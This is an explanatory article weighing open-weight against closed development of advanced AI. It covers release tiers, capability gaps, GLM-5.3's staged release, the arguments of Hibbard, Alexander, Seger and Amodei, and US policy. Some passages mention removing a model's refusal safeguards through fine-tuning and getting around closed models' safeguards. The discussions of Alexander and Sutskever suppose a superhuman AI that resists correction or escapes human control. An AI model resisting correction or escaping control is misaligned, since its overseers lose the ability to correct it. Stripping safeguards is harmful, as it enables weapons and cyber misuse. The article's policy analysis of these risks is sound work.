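# Open or closed development of advanced AI: which is safer, and how sure can anyone be?

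## What open and closed development mean

Open development of artificial intelligence (AI) means publishing AI systems so that anyone can download, run and change them. In closed development, the company that built a system keeps it on its own servers, and other people can use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface, if at all. Both practices are common at the end of 2026, and each has defenders who consider it safer.

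### Weights, training and interfaces

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion of them. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing compared with developing a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

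Anyone who has the weights can also continue the training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a purpose such as legal drafting or a minority language. Further training can change a model a great deal. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3*, the model card (the document that accompanies a published model), attributes every gain to additional training. On one test of long tasks at a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but someone who has the weights can remove that refusal through fine-tuning.

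A person who uses a closed model sends requests to the developer's server, which runs the model and returns its answers, so the user never holds the weights. An application programming interface, or API, lets other people's software use the model in the same way. Because all requests and answers pass through the developer's machines, the developer can filter them, keep records and close accounts. Together with refusal training, these measures make up a model's safeguards.

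### The range of release

Several degrees of openness lie between a model that never leaves the company and one that anybody can rebuild. The table below adapts a list from Bengio and colleagues and adds release to selected partners.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can no longer do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | See whatever results the developer publishes | Nothing lost, though it gets no outside testing | Flamingo (Google) |
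| Selected partners | A chosen few use the model on agreed terms | Keep the model's abilities to itself | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Public interface | Send requests, build products on the answers and, for some models, fine-tune a version that stays on the developer's servers | Pick its users one by one | Claude 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and pass on copies | Monitor use, ban a user, force a repair or withdraw the model | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek), Llama 4 (Meta) |
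| Weights with data and code | Inspect what went into the model and, with enough computing power, repeat or alter the training | Keep its method of production secret | Olmo (Ai2) |

The largest change comes when the weights become public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) marks that point with a break in the scale. Until then, a developer that discovers a problem can update its filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things. A site that hosts models can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find another. A repaired version helps only the users who choose to install it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2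 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its built-in safeguards, however well these resist cleverly worded requests.

Not everyone can run a downloadable model at home. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) put the minimum hardware requirement for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Many users of open-weight models therefore rent them from a hosting company, which may add its own safeguards, but users can switch hosts and the original developer cannot stop them.

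Closed weights stay closed only as long as nobody steals or leaks them. A thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but with a stronger model and without being bound by a licence. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

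### Open weights and open source

Journalists, companies and politicians often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects. It reserves the term for works that people may use, study, modify and share without asking permission. In the Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James applies this test to AI by dividing a model into weights, code and training data. An open-weight release includes only the weights. The Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it.

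The difference matters in practice because a programmer can read conventional software's source code line by line, whereas a file of 753 billion numbers reveals little about why a model answered as it did. Steen-James gives Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, as an example of what fuller release allows. Researchers had Olmo's full training data and copies of the model saved at different points in its training. They inserted new information into the data and watched how the model memorised it and later forgot it. They could not have run this experiment with only the final weights.

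Hardly any prominent release meets the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none provides the information about data that the definition requires. Even in a report with "open source" in its title, Mozilla calls any model with downloadable weights "open", which suggests how far the looser usage has spread. Exceptions outside the sixteen include Olmo and a Swiss national model. Mozilla reports that a public consortium trained the Swiss model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

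Licences are a further source of disagreement. Open-source licences place few conditions on users, while Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts what people may do with them. Terms can vary even between one company's models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but chose different terms for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, lists the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as restricted in use and its next model, released in January 2026, as unrestricted. A licence does little to stop someone who has already downloaded the weights and intends to commit a crime with them.

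Weights, moreover, are one thing among several that a developer may publish or withhold:

- Code: Meta's Llama releases included the code for running the models and left out the code for training them.
- Science and data: Z.ai described the training method behind GLM-5.3 but, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) noted, did not disclose the training data specific to the model.
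- Safety methods: before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned versions for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become, and then published the results.
- Goals and plans: twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 setting out how they intend to manage the risks of more capable models. Developers of closed models were among them.

A company can make some of these choices openly and others not. It might publish its safety research in full but keep its weights private, or release the weights without disclosing the training data. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, made the related point that the kind of openness that matters depends on the purpose, because training data may help an auditor explain a model's outputs, while someone who wants to reproduce the model needs nearly everything. An argument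 for openness about safety methods is therefore not, by itself, an argument for publishing weights.

### The position in late 2026

Chinese companies release most of the leading open-weight models. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are the best known. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out the far larger number of people who use a closed chatbot directly.

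American companies publish weights too, including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon, though several of them keep their strongest models closed. Google offers its smaller Gemma models for download but sells access to Gemini. Meta was for years the most prominent American advocate of open weights, but it made its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, available only through an interface. The Chinese company Alibaba has also kept some of its Qwen models behind an interface. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT series are closed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on its Intelligence Index. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open.

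The capability gap between open-weight and closed models is usually expressed as a length of time. The latest broad measurement is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used scores from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparison over time and identified when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, 368.

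The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight release. It measures how long ago the leading models first reached the level that open-weight models have now reached, so it doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match the current lead. It also leaves out models that companies use internally, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

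Other measurements give a similar or somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The later gap was 8 points on Epoch's scale, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, was about level overall with a closed OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months.

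The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because some makers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests, in which case the usual indexes overstate these models' abilities. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The broad indexes reasonably support a general gap of three to six months at the end of 2026, but there is a real chance that it is longer for work unlike the tests.

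### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, giving it to larger and larger groups and correcting faults along the way. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During that time, selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 28 August.

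Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, a remark repeated in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In the model card, Z.ai describes the cyber capability as emergent and says that it "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities but, according to DeepLearning.AI, had not planned for how much better it became at turning them into working attacks.

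Anthropic had staged a release differently in April, giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities, to trusted defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and consider the safeguards on the published GLM-5.3 lax.

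The two cases differ most in how much control each developer kept afterwards. Anthropic could widen or narrow its circle of partners at any time. Z.ai lost control of its model on the day of publication, and the company had acknowledged in advance that it could not govern how people used or modified it. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a single month and 40 versions that others have fine-tuned or compressed. A two-week delay lets a developer fix what testers find in that time and gives defenders a short head start. Only cost and the fear of falling behind keep a developer from choosing a longer delay.

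### Three questions in one debate

People who argue over open and closed AI are often answering different questions. One is whether a single developer should release a particular model, such as whether Z.ai should have published the weights of GLM-5.3 once it was finished and tested. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If a rival's equally capable weights are already online, one more set may add very little risk. The first developer to publish a dangerous ability may add much more.

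What the law should require is a separate question, because a law applies to many developers at once and only within its own territory. An American ban on open weights would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo's successor but would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro on servers around the world. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Legislators can also choose measures short of a ban, such as compulsory testing before release, but they have to consider who would enforce them. Someone can consistently believe that a company acted recklessly in publishing a model and that a law against doing so would do more harm than good.

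Another question is whether the world would be safer if the strongest models were widely available or if a small number of companies and governments held them. No single developer or government can choose between these outcomes, and a series of individually defensible decisions can still lead to the worse one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the previous release, can add up to a large one. The answer may also change over time. CSET observed that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more powerful ones later, so two people may disagree about "open AI" only because they are thinking of different years.

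## Three positions and their strongest cases

People who debate the release of advanced AI mostly hold one of three positions: that open development is safer, that closed development is safer, or that the answer depends on the model and how it is released. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued for openness in the late 2000s, and the writer Scott Alexander argued against it in 2015, when language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph. Large companies with products at stake now argue both sides. Each position rests on several premises, and someone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false or why the premises don't support the conclusion.

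### Open is safer

Defenders of openness argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can prove in advance that an advanced AI system will behave safely, so people have to find its faults by examining it.
2. More examiners find more faults, and publication lets anyone examine the system.
3. Closed models can fail, leak or serve bad ends without outsiders noticing.
4. Most people mean no harm. If they have models as capable as those of attackers, they can find weaknesses early and stop most attacks.
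5. A small group with sole control of the most capable AI would be tempted to use it for its own ends, and secrecy would hide this from everyone else.
6. These dangers are greater than the harm that people will do with published models.

Therefore, it is safer to publish advanced AI than to keep it closed.

Most of this already appears in *Open Source AI* by Bill Hibbard, who had spent years writing open-source graphics software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He begins with the risk that experts who act for other people, such as legislators and company directors, may serve themselves instead. The usual remedy is to make their decisions visible. The designers and funders of superhuman AI would be acting for all of humanity, whether they wanted to or not, and would have more to gain from cheating than anyone before them. Hibbard concludes that the public should be able to see the design.

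Hibbard's argument about errors responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who wanted to design an AI whose friendliness to humans could be proved mathematically. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. He thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if someone did produce a proof, he thought publishing it openly would be the best way to find mistakes in it.

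Hibbard accepted that secrecy had arguably helped with nuclear weapons, but he argued that AI is different. Nuclear weapons are useful only for killing, and the few who control them would lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity, would become more powerful, and could use AI to stop anyone else from developing it. Hibbard also addressed the objection that malicious or incompetent people would build harmful systems from open designs. He replied that benign and competent people had to outcompete them, and that their AI systems had to keep the harmful ones in check.

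Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave a different argument when they announced OpenAI in 2015. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, quotes their interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Asked to choose between a few AIs and many, Musk said "probably many is good", especially if each one extended an individual's will. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as humanity contains its bad members because most people are good. He said that if there were only one overwhelmingly powerful AI and it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, nothing could counteract it.

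Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, did not expect this balance because he predicted that only a few institutions would have the computing resources for human-level AI. He expected their lead to grow as intelligence brought in money and money bought more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could oversee those few systems. He most feared social manipulation, in which an AI subtly persuades the people it talks to on behalf of paying clients. He compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which trade secrecy let the company misrepresent what its software did.

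The two arguments differ in what a developer would need to publish. Musk and Altman's argument depends on many people being able to run comparable systems, so the developer would need to make the weights downloadable. For Hibbard, outsiders must be able to find out how a system works and what its owners use it for. Releasing weights would only partly help with this, and a closed developer could meet some of his demand without releasing them.

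Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, was for years the best-known advocate of openness inside a large company. He argued that people would eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, and that a handful of firms should not control what everyone reads. He also considered fears of runaway AI premature, and much of the case against publication rests on those fears.

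Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July, is now the most prominent statement of the open position. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, the model developers Mistral and Reflection, the security company CrowdStrike, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the letter was a response to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The US government had been considering action against such models. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign.

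Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. A broad community can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. A few closed models, by contrast, are single points of failure that others may breach or misuse, and they may fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

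The signatories word even their strongest claim cautiously, writing that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, a request that a reader could support while believing that open models are somewhat more dangerous than closed ones.

### Closed is safer

The opposing case has these premises:

1. Some advanced models can help people cause extreme harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, or may themselves escape human control.
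2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it in new dangerous abilities, and no known method reliably prevents this.
3. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair faults and withdraw the model. Publication permanently ends these powers.
4. When everybody can have a model, malicious and careless people have it too, and a few of them may be enough to cause a disaster.
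5. For some kinds of harm, defence is slower and costlier than attack.
6. Researchers, auditors and the public can get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.

Therefore, developers should keep highly capable models closed, at least at first.

The main worry in Alexander's essay is that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast AI research goes. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral saves time by skipping the tests, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join that team and give it a lead. If Dr. Good then publishes the work, the lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

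The argument depends on two assumptions, which Alexander states openly and took largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI rises from modest to superhuman ability too fast for many roughly equal AIs to balance one another. The second is that advanced AI is difficult to control. A company can fix faulty mapping software with an update, but a system more capable than its makers might resist correction. Alexander accepts that OpenAI's original plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because the remaining danger is that somebody uses sole possession of AI to gain too much power.

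Alexander thought the danger of concentrated control was much smaller. Microsoft had once looked like an unstoppable monopoly, he argued, but Apple and Google overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor would probably get AI too, and a government would act against a company that was becoming powerful enough to rival it. The United States had even held a brief monopoly on nuclear weapons and had done little with it. None of the outcomes he could imagine from concentrated control seemed as bad to him as human extinction. For the same reason, he was not very worried about a "Dr. Evil" who could control a superintelligence, since that villain would have solved a problem Alexander feared nobody would solve.

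In his 2016 reply, Hibbard challenged the story's weakest point by asking how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good. He also considered a fast takeoff unlikely, because early human-level systems would already use most of the available computing power efficiently and would still have to learn by interacting with the world. He thought governments could detect a secret project run by Dr. Amoral from the resources it consumed, and stop it, if public opinion strongly opposed secrecy.

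OpenAI's founders were less sure about openness in private. In an early email reproduced by Willison (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever relied on the same two assumptions as Alexander. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. The main threat he had in mind was therefore a rich rival, not an ordinary user. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting staff until then. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from the result, not that the company had to share the science.

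Later versions of the closed case require no takeoff. The fullest is by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, many of them researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accept that open-source software has made the world safer on balance and that open AI had done more good than harm up to 2023. They dispute that this record will carry over to highly capable models, and they give several reasons why openness may come to favour attackers:

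- Attackers can use the weights to disable safeguards and perhaps to add dangerous abilities.
- Weights reveal ways of exploiting a model that an attacker would have struggled to find otherwise.
- Finding a safety flaw in a model takes much time and money, and often nobody has a straightforward way to fix it.
- If the developer does produce a fix, it cannot make people install it, and an attacker has every reason to keep the faulty version.

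This also means a developer cannot rely on tests of the closed version of a model. People who fine-tune the published version, or combine it with other tools, can make it do things the developer could not have tested.

Seger and colleagues conclude only that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", and that these may become safe to publish as society gets better at withstanding misuse. Meanwhile, developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have, and involve the public in decisions about a model's development. Hardly anyone in the debate wants small or outdated models to stay closed.

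Some defenders of openness accept much of this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that opposes restrictions, grants that, all else equal, an open model is easier to misuse than a closed one, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and access controls measurably reduce risk in several categories. The disagreement is about how much this matters given other defences, such as banks that block fraudulent payments and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous materials.

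### It depends on the model

The argument for deciding case by case starts from marginal risk:

1. A release changes the level of danger only by adding to, or subtracting from, what people can already do.
2. The size of that change depends on the model's abilities, the kind of harm and the state of the defences, so neither form of development is always safer.
3. Tests and research before release can estimate the change well enough to guide a decision.
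4. A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.
5. Intermediate forms of release keep many of the benefits of openness at a lower risk.

Therefore, developers and governments should decide model by model, on the basis of evidence.

The standard method for estimating the change comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They observe that the same properties of open models produce both the benefits and the risks. For example, running a model privately lets a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to a company, but it also lets a criminal work unobserved. The net effect therefore has to be worked out for each type of misuse. The paper proposes six steps for doing so, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, and applies them to two examples.

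| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Individual hackers, small groups or states search for flaws they can exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Establish the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and a single flaw is enough for them | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images of women |
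| 3. Establish the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own use of the tools | Platforms take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use by attackers | Vast numbers of images, some from models fine-tuned on a specific person, and documented victims |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk | Fairly easily: defenders can use the models too and have better access to their own systems | With difficulty: the models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can remove specialised models and the images |
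| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and the offence-defence balance does not change much | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first example and considerable in the second. This contrast is the best evidence for the position, because the same method led to opposite conclusions about two uses of open models. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. In their view, that didn't make the studies wrong, but none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger. Some of the fiercest disputes were between people who had examined different steps. For example, a language model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. A researcher who stopped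 there would be alarmed, but one who compared that information with what an internet search finds might not be.

The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and was explicitly conditional on a stable offence-defence balance. Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3's hacking ability in August 2026 is the kind of news that requires repeating the assessment. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. It looks higher against a closed model with excellent safeguards than against one whose safeguards a clever user can get around, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe.

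Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. It covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which an AI takes over, which they call speculative, so their method cannot address Alexander's argument. It also does not account for the combined risk of many releases in a row, each only slightly riskier than the one before.

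### The United States since 2024

The US government endorsed the case-by-case approach in July 2024. A 2023 executive order by President Biden had asked for advice on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government gather evidence through research, audits and risk indicators, evaluate it, and restrict access to models if the danger became great enough. That evidence would include how long open models take to match new abilities in closed models. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) advised against restrictions on the systems then available.

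NTIA also identified the main weakness of waiting for evidence. Proof that a model is dangerous may come only after someone has built or released a model with the dangerous ability. If that model is open, the proof comes too late to act on.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration generally resisted rules that might slow AI development. Mondaq (2026) therefore called the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 a notable departure. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models could then voluntarily give the government early access for security testing.

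Officials described the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, the framework covered only closed-source models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

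CBS News reported that the government had still not published the framework by 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Stan argued that keeping the framework secret favoured the large companies that had read it, because the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

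NTIA had wanted the government to monitor open models closely, but the framework, as officials first described it, tested only closed ones, whose developers can still repair or withdraw them after release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The test is American and relies on developers choosing to cooperate, so it does not cover most of the leading open-weight developers, which are Chinese.

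### Tiered release

Tiered release places tighter restrictions on riskier models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers should have to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly. Most models would still have open weights. If a more dangerous model had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download its weights, through an application process like the one for medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use it without obtaining its weights.

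Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world would never have them. They also describe what happens when companies apply no common standard. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Less than a week later, DeepSeek released an updated R1 for anyone to download, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. No one had required DeepSeek to test R1 for the weapons risk. General benchmarks don't measure that risk, so the higher scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

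Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI published the most detailed scheme, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to selected users. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

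To place a model, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it and what abilities they could extract from it. It then compares the resulting exposure with how much harm society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year can therefore become acceptable later, once hospitals, banks and software companies have better defences. Tse and colleagues require developers to assess both how the model behaves as released and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. An ordinary criminal may lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but can use the altered model once a single expert has removed them and shared the result. So an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

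How much testing an open model needs depends on how capable it is compared with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring after release. One at the same level would get a standard set of tests, and one well behind would need only light checks. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out loss of control over AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Loss of control was Alexander's main reason for keeping AI closed.

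Restricted tiers protect the public only while the people given access keep the weights to themselves. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights were soon circulating on the internet. Sandboxes avoid this by keeping the weights on the developer's machines, but they give researchers less freedom. Staging often only delays full publication. Tse and colleagues' example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published after two weeks.

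### Amodei's post and the demand for evidence

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open-weights letter, Dario Amodei explained in a post for Anthropic why the company had not signed it. According to earlier reports, US officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models, and some people suspected Anthropic of wanting such a ban. Amodei rejected such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals and terrorists from using them.

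He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. This concern has little to do with openness, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second concern is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will act against their developers' intentions. Here he thinks open weights are "potentially" riskier than closed ones, because the developer gives up control of them.

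Amodei asked for three measures: tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against the large-scale training of models on a competitor's outputs (called distillation), and mandatory safety testing. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, would be tested before release, while less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thought the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

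He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputed its premises that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, whereas protecting a population takes years even when everything goes well, as it did with the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

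The AI Frontiers commentary contains the most direct answer to the reasoning behind Amodei's post, though it appeared eleven months earlier. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses a proven, unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also argues that an estimate of risk should account for how confident anyone can be in it, as well as how likely and how severe the harm is. In its view, restrictions based on weak estimates are sure to do harm, because they leave everyone dependent on a few companies for an essential technology, a situation it calls "digital feudalism".

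Amodei and AI Frontiers are fairly close on policy. AI Frontiers would accept a rule that developers of frontier models obtain outside evaluations, share the results with government institutes and document why they chose to release. That is most of what Amodei means by testing. The remaining difference is over what to do when a model's tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers would let the developer publish the model, Özcan and colleagues would hold it back until someone showed it to be safe, and Amodei's post leaves the question open. The dispute over who should bear the burden of proof is therefore separate from the dispute over how dangerous open models are.

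In August 2025, the commentary could still rest partly on the claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim aged quickly. Within a year, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview and Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3, both because of what attackers might do with the models.

### Who profits from which answer

Many signatories of the July letter make money when open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Dell sells the servers. Microsoft and IBM rent out computing power, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Mistral builds its business on open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay a closed developer for every request. The letter's requests match these interests closely. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power, and they defend distillation, which helps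 smaller developers catch up. Özcan and colleagues describe a further motive for giving away a model, which is to drive its price to zero and increase demand for the company's other products.

Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed models, and free models of similar quality threaten that income. Axios reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. The measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a closed developer can comply with most safety rules more easily than an open one. OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI income from closed models. They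 still signed the letter, but both publish smaller open-weight models, and neither wanted to look like an opponent of openness once its rivals had signed.

Supporters of the middle position also have interests. Z.ai helped write a framework that cites Z.ai's own release as a good example. Most of the people who developed the marginal-risk method work at universities or non-profits, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all benefit from open models. They wrote in a personal capacity.

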